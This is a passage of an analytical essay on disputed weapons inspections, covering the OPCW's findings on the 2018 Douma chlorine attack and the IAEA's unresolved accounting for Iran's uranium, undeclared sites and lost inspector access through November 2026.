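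The experiments on the alternatives were more decisive. The IIT's experts calculated that the cylinder had to hit the bedroom roof at 50 metres per second or more to break through. The only taller building close enough to drop it from would have given a fall of less than 16 metres, and a replica dropped from 16 metres did not penetrate a reconstructed roof. Placing the cylinders by hand would have meant carrying two assemblies, each weighing nearly 300 kilograms if full, up several flights of stairs under bombardment in a crowded town, without anyone reporting it. Whoever placed them would also have needed craters with matching damage at both sites.

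### The chlorine traces

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so inspectors who arrive two weeks later have to look for compounds it leaves behind. The gas reacts with substances in wood, paint and concrete and attaches chlorine atoms to them. The claim that the attack was staged holds only if bleach or pesticide could have left the same compounds.

Phenols, ring-shaped molecules present in many materials, were the most informative compounds. Bleach can attach up to three chlorine atoms to a phenol, producing trichlorophenol. Each added atom makes the molecule less reactive, and no published study has reported bleach adding a fourth. Chlorine gas at high concentration can add a fourth, producing tetrachlorophenol, which laboratories found in both buildings. Tetrachlorophenol is also an impurity in pentachlorophenol, an old wood preservative, but the laboratories found no pentachlorophenol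 alongside it.

The second clue came from conifer wood in a basement water-tank support in one building and the bed frame in the other. Both contained trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride, which chlorine gas by itself produces in such wood. Someone faking the evidence with other chemicals would have had to apply bleach and hydrochloric acid separately, rinse the wood thoroughly in between, and know which pieces the inspectors would take.

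Tests of the concentrations partly answer the second inspector's complaint. A few parts per billion of a chlorinated compound do not alone show how much gas was in the room, so one laboratory exposed pieces of the sampled wood to concentrated chlorine and measured how much more trichlorophenol formed. The level rose fivefold in the pieces most heavily exposed before the test and a hundredfold in the least exposed. The most exposed pieces had therefore already formed about a fifth of the trichlorophenol the experiment could produce, and the least exposed about a hundredth. The more exposed wood in the roof-cylinder building came from floor level, where a gas heavier than air would collect.

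Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the building where people died, a third party, not the OPCW's inspectors, collected the concrete containing tetrachlorophenol on 8 April 2018. The IIT reconstructed the concrete's chain of custody up to its arrival at a laboratory in late July. In the other building, the FFM itself collected the relevant samples, from a pillow cover and from paint on the wall. The argument about bleach also depends on nobody having documented a reaction, which does not prove that one cannot occur. The significance of the conifer compounds became widely known only through the FFM's own investigation, so it is very unlikely that anyone planted them. But when the FFM did its work, outsiders had no earlier literature on this point to check it against.

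Russia has largely abandoned this part of the dispute. In a paper to the United Nations in May 2019, it wrote that it did "not contest" that the cylinders may have contained chlorine gas, as the OPCW noted. Two years later, Syria's message about the air strike called them "two chlorine cylinders". Both governments could still say that someone else had put the cylinders there, but they no longer needed to claim that the traces had been faked with bleach.

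### The victims' symptoms

People who smell chlorine usually run from it, because even small amounts sting the eyes and throat. The victims in Douma died close together inside the building, many with foam at the mouth and nose. According to minutes of a June 2018 meeting, which WikiLeaks later published, toxicologists whom the FFM consulted saw no correlation between these symptoms and chlorine. Critics have cited the minutes ever since, because the FFM's final report did not mention the toxicologists' opinion.

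The FFM's inspectors arrived after the burials and had no autopsy records or samples from the dead, and in 2019 the FFM concluded that it could not precisely link the symptoms to a specific chemical.

In 2023 the IIT answered with an explanation based on dose. It estimated that the concentration of gas in the building was at least 1,000 parts per million. Concentrations above 400 kill within minutes. In both models of how the gas spread, people in the third-floor apartments almost certainly could not have escaped after about 20 seconds, nor people on the second floor after about 60. The gas was lethal on every floor within three minutes.

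The victims' precautions probably exposed them to more gas. Chlorine sinks, so residents of eastern Ghouta had learned to climb to higher floors during a gas attack, but in this building the gas came from the roof. Survivors described people leaving the basement and going up, and rescuers found most of the dead on the first and second floors and the stairs.

A toxicologist new to the case read anonymised accounts from 55 people and found them consistent with a rapid release of concentrated chlorine. The IIT attributed the twisted limbs and loss of bladder control in some victims to seizures from lack of oxygen. It gave less explanation for the constricted pupils it saw in the videos. Doctors associate this sign with nerve agents, but no sample contained any trace of one.

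On the claim that someone had moved the bodies there, medical staff did not report any wounds, and the authenticated videos showed none. Rigor mortis had fully set in when rescuers carried the dead out early on 8 April, which put the deaths no more than 9 to 16 hours earlier. That estimate includes the time of the attack, but it does not rule out deaths elsewhere on the same day.

The IIT acknowledged that none of the symptoms is exclusive to chlorine and that they may be inconclusive on their own. It argues that they are consistent with the samples, the gas models and the location of the bodies. A critic can still object that no doctor working for the OPCW examined any of the bodies, and further laboratory work on the 2018 samples can't remedy that.

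### The OPCW's inquiry into the leaks

After Henderson's assessment leaked, the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into breaches of confidentiality. The investigators concluded that both inspectors had broken the organisation's rules on protecting confidential information, and Arias presented the results in February 2020. The investigators did not test whether the cylinders had fallen from the air.

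Arias then told member states that the two inspectors were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. He said Henderson was not part of the FFM and had given it minor support, and pointed out that the second inspector had left the organisation in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Henderson and his supporters rejected this description of his role because he had worked at the sites in Douma.

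The OPCW's explanation for leaving Henderson's assessment out of the FFM report shows that the work of the FFM and the IIT was hard to separate. Arias said that the assessment pointed towards attribution, which was outside the FFM's mandate, and that the organisation had therefore told Henderson to give it to the IIT. This was formally correct, but only the Syrian government and its allies had aircraft over Douma, so anyone who said that a cylinder fell from an aircraft had more or less said who dropped it. The FFM could not avoid the subject altogether, and it commissioned three expert reports on the damage to the buildings. All three concluded that the impact of the rooftop cylinder had made its crater. The IIT confirmed that those reports have never been published in full, whereas Henderson's assessment is publicly available.

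### Testimony since the fall of Assad

In April 2018 Russia brought residents and medical workers from Douma to The Hague, where they told journalists that there had been no chemical attack. After Assad's government fell in December 2024, medics who had treated casualties in Douma told the news agency AFP that Assad's officials had pressured them to give false testimony to international investigators.

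The medics' accounts agree with what the IIT had heard while Assad was still in power. In 2023 it reported reliable indications, from different sources, that medical staff and first responders who knew about the incident had faced threats and coercion. The IIT did not use these indications to identify the perpetrator, so the medics' later statements neither remove nor add a basis for its conclusion.

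The new testimony weakens the claim that the attack was staged. Supporters of that claim had relied on hospital workers saying that nothing unusual had happened. But the medics spoke after a change of government, when witnesses might have been under pressure to say the opposite. A doctor in the emergency room also could not have seen what fell on a roof 200 metres away, and many of the symptoms that doctors saw there could have had other causes, including dust from the bombing. The testimony helps show whether patients arrived with signs of gas poisoning and why some witnesses denied it, but it adds nothing about the helicopter.

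### Soundness, dissent and Russia's position

The OPCW's finding that chlorine from air-dropped cylinders killed people in Douma is sound by the standard it used. Critics have raised real difficulties, especially about the bedroom cylinder and the lack of autopsies. But each difficulty concerns one part of the evidence, and no critic has offered a single account of who carried the cylinders, made the craters and brought in 43 dead people unseen. The attribution to the Syrian air force is somewhat less secure than the finding that a helicopter was involved, because it depends on ruling out Russian crews without Russian or Syrian flight data. Any surviving Syrian records are now held by a government that cooperates with the OPCW.

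The dissenters were probably wrong on the main point, but the OPCW handled their dissent poorly, which made its finding less credible to people who might have been persuaded. It had good reasons to enforce confidentiality, since leaks can endanger witnesses. But its public reply focused on the two inspectors' conduct when outsiders wanted an answer to the inspectors' arguments. The OPCW did not answer Henderson in detail until January 2023, more than three and a half years after the leak. By then many people had concluded that it was hiding something, and the unpublished expert reports gave them a reason to keep thinking so.

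It is much harder to argue that better evidence would have persuaded Russia. On 9 April 2018, twelve days before an OPCW inspector took the first sample, Russia's defence ministry announced that its representatives had found no casualties and no trace of chemical weapons in Douma. When the FFM reported chlorine in 2019, Russia accepted that the cylinders may have held it but still said that the White Helmets had staged the attack. Its 2022 letter to the IIT objected only to the team's mandate. Russia could have offered records of flights over Douma on the evening of the attack, which would have been the most direct test of its account.

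## Access: what an inspector can conclude without seeing the site

The IIT could at least work from the samples that the FFM had taken in Douma. In Iran, IAEA inspectors have had to report on uranium they cannot locate, on places that Iran had cleared before they arrived and, since June 2025, on plants they cannot enter. Many of their conclusions are therefore about what they could not establish. Iran replies that a gap in the inspectors' knowledge is not evidence against it.

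### Accounting for uranium

The IAEA checks a state's nuclear material much as an auditor checks a company's books. Article 7 of Iran's safeguards agreement requires Iran to keep a national system of accounts for its nuclear material, and requires the IAEA to verify that none of it has gone to weapons.

The state first declares its facilities, their designs, the material each one holds, and every transfer in or out. By June 2026 Iran had declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors then count containers, weigh some of them, and analyse samples to find the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons need about 90 per cent.

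Between visits, seals on the containers and cameras in the halls show whether anyone has touched the material inspectors measured. As long as that record is unbroken, inspectors can still rely on an old measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and if it is lost, inspectors have to measure the material again.

For each period they draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

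The difference between the amount of uranium a site should have and the amount measured there is almost never exactly zero, because instruments err and some uranium sticks to pipes. Inspectors estimate how large a difference measurement error could produce and ask the state to explain anything well beyond that. The difference does not show why material is missing. Someone may have taken it, a clerk may have entered a wrong weight, or the starting amount on record may have been false.

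One such gap concerns the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where Iran made uranium metal in undeclared experiments between 1995 and 2000. In 2003 and 2004 Iran declared how much uranium the leftover waste contained. In March 2022 it dissolved the waste and some metal items at its conversion plant in Isfahan. Iran had declared 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium, but inspectors verified a different amount.

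The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025) describes what followed. Iran corrected the Isfahan accounts in February 2024, and the IAEA considered the discrepancy there settled. But the correction created a discrepancy in Tehran, because if the waste had held less uranium than Iran declared twenty years earlier, some of the uranium in the experiments had gone elsewhere. In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that measurement error could not explain the shortfall, and that summer it raised its estimate of the missing amount. Iran answered in October that the calculation was "not correct" and that the Isfahan accounts would have to be revised again.

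In *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a note circulated by the IAEA, Iran's mission in Vienna argues in Iran's defence that the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. Intact seals are good evidence that nobody removed uranium after that date, but they cannot show how much Iran had left out of the containers before they were sealed.

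### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors call a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Iran disputed the IAEA's power to check completeness in a note published by Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2014). The note quotes the IAEA's position that its Board has confirmed since 1992 that the standard safeguards agreement "authorizes and requires" the Agency to check both. In 1992, the Board had recently learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside facilities that passed inspection.

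Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct because it tells them where to go and what they should find. Checking that it is complete would mean showing that there is no undeclared uranium anywhere in a large country, which no number of clean sites can prove. Inspectors can look for things that do not fit the declaration in satellite images, trade records, other governments' intelligence and dust. They wipe surfaces with cloth, since cleaning a building rarely removes every particle, and laboratories analyse single particles to see whether anyone has processed or enriched the uranium.

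Two further instruments make the search easier, and Iran applies neither. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Iran signed it in 2003 but never brought it into force, and stopped applying it provisionally in February 2021. The IAEA says that without the protocol there can be no credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material. The other instrument, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older version required the report only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

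Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in 2021. It calls the rule a voluntary measure tied to the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA replies that Iran accepted the rule in 2003, twelve years before the deal, and that under Article 39 of the safeguards agreement such arrangements can be changed only by mutual consent. The IAEA has the stronger argument, because Iran's obligation predates the deal.

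The distinction also affects how to read the IAEA's annual conclusions. For 2024 the agency concluded that "the declared nuclear material in 31 States, including Iran, remained in peaceful activities". This finding is in Iran's favour but covers only declared material, although Iran quotes it as an acquittal.

### The four undeclared locations

In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about possible nuclear material and activities at four places it had not declared. Inspectors entered three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of man-made origin at each.

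Turquzabad is a district of Tehran with a yard of warehouses and shipping containers. Israel's prime minister publicly called the yard a secret nuclear store in September 2018. From early November, satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground, and inspectors took samples the following February. They found processed natural uranium, slightly depleted uranium, and low-enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors and is almost absent in nature. This mixture cannot come from soil or ore. The IAEA concluded that containers there had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both, and that some had been moved intact in 2018 to an unknown location.

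Iran said the place had stored detergents, food, tyres and scrap, and that a tenant had altered the ground at the landlord's request before handing it back. It also said workers had dismantled every container on the spot. In August 2023 Iran promised to tell the IAEA where the pieces had gone, but by February 2025 it had not done so.

The IAEA assesses that Varamin was a pilot plant where Iran milled uranium ore between 1999 and 2003 and converted small amounts of it to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Workers demolished most of the buildings in 2004. The particles collected in August 2020 are consistent with uranium conversion. Iran said the plant had extracted sodium sulphate, a common industrial salt, until this became unprofitable in 2004, and that only one building had changed. Inspectors found no trace of sodium sulphate.

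At Marivan, the IAEA's information is consistent with explosive experiments to prepare for using neutron detectors, which would be part of testing a weapon design. Iran described the bunker there as a depot for defusing old munitions in a disused mine, and blamed scrap hunters for demolishing a nearby building. In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium particles, and the IAEA stopped pursuing the question.

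Inspectors took no samples at Lavisan-Shian in this inquiry because the site had been levelled in 2003 and 2004, which Iran said was for an expressway. The IAEA assesses that Iran drilled a disc of natural uranium metal there to make flakes, then processed the flakes chemically at least twice. The Agency stopped pursuing this issue too in January 2022, citing Iran's silence, the state of the site and the time that had passed.

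The IAEA describes the questions about Marivan and Lavisan-Shian as "no longer outstanding". The Agency stopped asking what Iran had done at the two sites but kept its assessment of it. Iran takes the phrase to mean that the Agency cleared the sites, which the February 2025 report rules out. The phrase was badly chosen, since a reader would naturally take it as Iran does.

Iran's account of the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin changed. In June 2023 it said it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find their origin. Two years later its mission in Vienna wrote that the security authorities had found new clues pointing to sabotage.

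The sabotage theory does not explain why anyone scraped the ground at Turquzabad, and a saboteur would also have had to plant several kinds of uranium in one place and conversion residue in another. Sabotage is still possible, since Israel has carried out covert operations against Iran's nuclear programme. The dismantled containers would have been the obvious evidence of contamination, but Iran never said where they were. In June 2025 it offered more information about the sabotage network, though this was not a technical explanation for the particles.

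### What the IAEA concluded in May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a full assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025 as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The most detailed public summary is *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* by Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), written for a Washington institute that is strongly critical of Iran. They report that the IAEA for the first time connected the four locations with each other and with the uranium missing from the Tehran laboratory.

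In this reconstruction, Iran made about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal at the laboratory and used some of it at Lavisan-Shian for small neutron sources, devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. In 2003 it carried out four explosive tests at Marivan with full-scale implosion systems. It moved equipment from Varamin to Turquzabad, where it kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment until 2018. The IAEA could not tell whether the missing uranium still existed or whether Iran had used it up or mixed it with declared stock.

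The IAEA concluded that three of the locations were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Albright and colleagues name them as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, but UN News (2025), reporting Grossi's speech to the Board, lists Turquzabad instead of Lavisan-Shian. The Agency also found "no credible indications" of such a programme continuing, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025) stressed.

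The evidence for these conclusions varies in strength. The IAEA's own particle measurements establish that uranium was present at three places where Iran had declared none. The IAEA inferred what Iran was doing there partly from documents and photographs, many of which Iran says came from Israel and are forgeries. The evidence for Lavisan-Shian is the weakest, because there are no samples to check the documents against.

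Iran also complained that it first learned of several allegations from the report, including those about the neutron sources and the hexafluoride cylinders at Varamin. If so, the IAEA should have put them to Iran beforehand, because a state that has had no chance to answer allegations can cite that as a reason to reject the findings.

Iran also objects that the Board closed the whole file in December 2015. The IAEA had issued a "final assessment" of past questions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, and the Board then ended its consideration of the matter. That decision gives Iran a fair point about reopening old questions based on old documents, but it can't have settled the origin of particles that inspectors collected in 2019 and 2020.

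### Iran's argument that no report found diversion

Iran's central defence is that the Agency has not established a breach. Its ambassador in Vienna, Najafi (2026), told the Board in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that in 25 years of inspections the Agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material. He argued that Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the Board cannot order Iran to remedy a violation that the Agency has not established.

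His factual claim matches the reports, since none of them states that the IAEA verified a diversion. His reading of Article XII.C is doubtful, because the article contains no standard of proof.

In June 2025 the Board made two findings against Iran, neither of which was that Iran had diverted anything. The first was that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and in time over undeclared material were themselves non-compliance. Carlson had likewise written in 2022 that a refusal to cooperate in applying the safeguards agreement could amount to non-compliance. The second finding was that the Agency could not verify that no diversion had taken place, which is enough under the agreement for the Board to act. Najafi's argument bears on the second finding but barely affects the first.

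To answer the first, Iran has to show that it cooperated, and it has some evidence. It let inspectors into three of the locations, answered letters and accepted more inspections than any comparable country. Of the 682 IAEA inspections in 2024 in states without an Additional Protocol in force, 493 were in Iran. But most of these were at declared facilities, and the Board's complaint concerned undeclared ones. In September 2023 Iran also barred several experienced inspectors. The agreement permits this, but the IAEA said it had seriously affected its work at the enrichment plants. Iran replied that 125 inspectors remained assigned to the country.

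A better objection is that the Board may be asking for the impossible. A state that never had undeclared uranium cannot produce records of it, so if inspectors treat every denial as a failure to cooperate, an innocent state cannot clear itself. This objection would be strong if the IAEA had started from suspicion alone, but at Varamin and Turquzabad it started from uranium in its own samples and asked Iran how the uranium got there. Iran may not know, but then one would expect it to help trace the containers.

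When the IAEA writes that it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", it means that it cannot tell whether diversion occurred. Iran treats this as a finding of no diversion when it writes that the absence of evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of its programme. Some of Iran's opponents treat it as a finding that diversion did occur.

The more likely inspectors are to detect a diversion, the stronger the evidence that none took place when they find nothing. Suppose they would detect a diversion with probability *p* and never raise a false alarm. If they detect nothing, the odds that one took place are multiplied by 1 − *p*. With frequent inspections, seals and cameras, *p* might be 0.9, so a clean report cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were. Without access, *p* is close to zero and the odds barely change. The 2024 conclusion on Iran's declared material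 was therefore informative, but the lack of any reported diversion since the summer of 2025 is very weak evidence that none has occurred.

Iran itself made the same point about Varamin when it wrote that the IAEA's failure to trace sodium sulphate did not necessarily mean that nobody had extracted any. The principle is sound and applies equally to uranium.

### What the IAEA knew in November 2026

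Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA's main doubt about Iran concerned uranium, probably amounting to kilograms, that Iran should have declared two decades earlier. It now concerns Iran's entire declared stock of enriched uranium. The Agency had warned Iran in a letter of 29 January 2026 that without reports and access it would be unable to rule out diversion of declared material, and Grossi's November report confirmed that it could not rule this out.

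Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported on 27 February that Iran had since let them into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction at Karun. The war that began the next day ended this access. Inspectors have since been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant, including from 1 to 3 June and, as JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports, from 12 to 15 September. Bushehr burns Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 per cent, and visits there reveal little about the rest of the programme.

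Most news reports cite 440.9 kilograms for Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which is the IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the Agency calculated the rest from the plants' operating records. At 60 per cent, this stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would supply about ten after further enrichment. The IAEA normally verifies such material monthly, but by November 2026 it had not done so for seventeen months, and it could not locate another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent or less.

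Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnel complex, but inspectors cannot tell without going in whether the vehicles were moving uranium, clearing rubble or doing neither.

The Agency knows even less about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant (IFEP). Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA's November report, which states that the Agency "does not know IFEP's exact location" or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in the tunnels. If Iran had reported the plant when it decided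 to build it, as modified Code 3.1 requires, inspectors would have known about it earlier.

The IAEA also lost track of Iran's centrifuges years before the strikes. Since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them, and it cannot say how many Iran has. This weakens any assurance that Iran has declared all its enrichment plants, because the IAEA cannot check whether centrifuges are missing from the known sites.

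Najafi blames the war for the break in the record, but whoever is to blame, the IAEA still cannot reach a conclusion. The war is relevant to whether Iran is at fault for keeping inspectors out, but it does not explain every refusal. The safeguards agreement requires a special report on the location and status of nuclear material after an event such as an attack (Associated Press, 2025), and Iran could write one without letting anyone into a damaged building. In February 2026 the IAEA also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, but by November Iran had still not let it see the plans.

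If inspectors return, they will have to take a new inventory and compare it with the figures from June 2025. If the containers are intact and the weights match, they could restore much of the record quickly. Uranium under a collapsed hall is harder to account for, because until someone digs it out, it leaves the same gap in the material balance as uranium someone has carried away.

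## Political motive: votes, sanctions and military strikes after a finding

Iranian officials say that other governments use the IAEA's reports as a pretext for punishing or attacking their country, and Syria and Russia said much the same about the OPCW. This objection concerns what governments do with a report, so even a full inventory of Iran's uranium would not answer it. A state can raise it while accepting that the inspectors have the right to investigate and that they measure accurately.

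### The Board's votes on Iran

Between 2020 and 2024 the Board passed five resolutions telling Iran to cooperate with the inquiry into undeclared uranium, all listed in the IAEA resolution of June 2025. Support fell from 26 votes in November 2022, according to The Iran Primer, to 19 two years later, according to its *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024). The finding of non-compliance in June 2025, a much graver step, also received 19 votes.

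| Vote | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Rebuked Iran for not cooperating with the inquiry | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| 21 November 2024 | Censured Iran again and asked Grossi for a full assessment | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded full cooperation and information on enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
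| 10 June 2026 | Demanded a complete account of the uranium and access to check it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the last four resolutions. Russia and China voted against all four. Burkina Faso joined them in June 2025, and Niger joined them in the other three votes.

In June 2025 the sponsors of the IAEA censure chose not to report Iran to the Security Council straight away. A US official said this was meant to show that diplomacy was still possible, according to Axios' *Iran vows new nuclear steps in response to IAEA censure*. Iran was due to hold talks with the United States in Oman that Sunday. Iran responded on the day of the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" and faster centrifuges for its underground plant at Fordow.

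Israel attacked Iran the next day, 13 June, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. On 2 July Iran's president signed the law suspending cooperation with the Agency. In Cairo on 9 September, Iran and Grossi agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites.

Iran blamed the Board's next resolution, passed on 20 November, for the end of that arrangement. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the vote had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation" and that Iran considered the arrangement terminated. But Davenport (2025) notes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran had announced the arrangement was void before the vote, without formally telling the Agency, and that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the IAEA's report of 12 November.

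A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought 40 days of heavy fighting. The Board passed its June resolution within hours of the United States and Iran exchanging strikes, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*. By September the two sides were again close to open war. In the week the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

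The Board took fifteen months to report Iran's non-compliance, although Article XII.C of the Statute says it "shall" do so. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) stresses this obligation and adds that the Board had put off the report three times by March 2026. When the sponsors introduced the June 2026 resolution, in a statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they said they had waited to give Iran time to choose a different path, and that the substance of the report was "in Iran's hands". They were using the timing of a legal duty as leverage in a negotiation. This was political, although the delay worked in Iran's favour and did not change what the inspectors had found.

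### Iran's argument about war

Iran argues that the Board's members are governments, some of them its enemies. The United States proposed the resolution of June 2025 and bombed Iran ten days later. No court would let a party to a dispute judge it and then carry out the sentence. According to Reuters, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, Iran's mission in Vienna called the resolution political and pointed out that the Board had not adopted it by consensus. The Statute requires only a majority, so the lack of consensus has no legal effect, but it shows how divided the Board was.

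Iran also argues that its openness did not protect it. The enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow were under IAEA inspection when Israel and the United States attacked them. *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, an article by Hezbollah's television channel, Al-Manar, claims that unfounded IAEA warnings preceded both wars and served as the attackers' justification.

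Iran also fears that inspections could help its enemies choose targets. According to ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account of the Board's November 2026 meeting, Tehran believes that the United States can see the inspectors' information and might use it to plan strikes. Information could reach the United States without a spy in the Agency, because Grossi's confidential reports go to member governments, including the United States, and news agencies regularly obtain copies. If Iran told inspectors where its enriched uranium was, it could not count on the location staying secret.

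The safeguards agreement has no rules for inspecting a plant that another country has bombed and threatens to bomb again. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that the conditions for normal safeguards "have been destroyed", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities*. In November 2026 Iran, Russia and China jointly demanded an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats and credible assurances that neither would recur, and said that verification could fully resume only then. The Agency accepts part of the premise, and its report of 13 November acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation", according to Hürriyet Daily News.

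Grossi answers that the agreement remains in force and that its implementation "cannot be suspended by Iran under any circumstances", words the four sponsors quoted to the Board in June 2026. His legal argument is the stronger one. The agreement may have no wartime rules, but it also has no clause that lets a state stop applying it in wartime, and a state cannot normally use its own legislation to excuse breaching a treaty.

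Iran's strongest legal point is Najafi's phrase "materially impossible", which matches the wording of force majeure. That doctrine excuses a state from an obligation for as long as an irresistible event makes it materially impossible to perform. It may cover access to a collapsed and contaminated hall, but probably not the written report on uranium that Iran owes the Agency. According to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, an article by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, Najafi said that wartime conditions prevented Iran from preparing this information, for reasons of safety and security. Danger is a weaker legal excuse than impossibility. The four Western governments said in November that there was "currently no technical reason" to keep inspectors out of the damaged sites.

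Grossi opposes the attacks too. He told the Board in September 2026 that attacks on nuclear facilities anywhere create unacceptable risks for people and the environment. Al-Manar complains that the Agency has not condemned them, and Iran's mission has urged Grossi to call on the United States and Israel to stop. He answers to a Board that includes the United States, and only the attackers can give the assurances Iran wants. The US position has been unclear. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 13 November 2026 that no more military action was needed. Four days later, according to JNS, American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island in what the US military called self-defence.

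Iran also asked the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026 to consider prohibiting attacks on nuclear sites under safeguards. The request is self-interested but sensible. If such a rule existed and attackers respected it, a state could answer inspectors' questions without worrying that its answers would help another country choose what to bomb.

### What the sequence shows about cause

Israel attacked Iran on a Friday, the day after the Board voted, but evidence from the day of the vote suggests that the vote did not cause the attack. Axios reported that day that Israel was already preparing for possible strikes, that the United States had moved some staff out of the region, and that the nuclear talks were close to collapse. An air campaign against a country the size of Iran takes far longer than a day to plan. The resolution did not authorize the use of force, and Israel did not have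 a vote on it.

The vote may still have affected when Israel attacked, or how much criticism it expected. A formal finding against Iran, the first in twenty years, made an attack easier to defend in public. The Israeli government has not released the records that could show whether it would have attacked that week without the finding. The timing would also fit a common cause, since Grossi's assessment of 31 May, the size of the enriched stock and the failing talks worried both the Board's majority and the Israeli government.

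Iran has a stronger case if it claims only that inspectors' findings give attackers a justification than if it claims that the Agency started the wars. Neither claim would make the findings false, since a government that wants to attack will cite true reports as readily as false ones, and true ones are more useful to it.

The strikes had a much clearer effect on inspection, because they ended the inspectors' regular visits to the enrichment plants and removed most of the Agency's means of answering the questions in its own report. Iran called the June 2026 resolution "whitewashing military aggression" for this reason, and the order of events supports at least its point that inspectors had access before the strikes.

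Iran's leaders have linked the Board's votes to cuts in cooperation. The Straits Times notes that Iran has answered earlier resolutions by expanding its nuclear work or limiting inspections, and the new enrichment plant of June 2025 fits that pattern. Iran's response in September 2026 was different. It had warned that it would retaliate if the Board reported it to the Security Council, but its mission's first reaction did not mention retaliation, and inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant three days after the vote. Iran seems to apply different criteria to inspections of damaged enrichment sites than to inspections of power reactors.

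The link between a finding and its consequences is simpler for sanctions. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and in February 2006 it asked the Director General to report the matter to the Security Council. The Council demanded in July that Iran suspend enrichment, and imposed sanctions in December when Iran did not. It widened them in 2007, 2008 and 2010. The United States added its own restrictions, which cut Iran off from many of its trading partners. Iran therefore knew from experience how much harm a Board resolution could lead to. A referral probably would not lead to Council sanctions now. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the 2026 referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block action, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*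 (2026).

Governments have also attacked without waiting for a finding. The United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian government sites on 14 April 2018, a week after the chlorine attack on Douma and a week before an OPCW inspector took the first sample there. Russia and Syria already had a stake in the result, and Russia could now say that the three governments did too, because a finding of no chemical attack would have embarrassed them badly.

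### Syria's vote and Russia's seat

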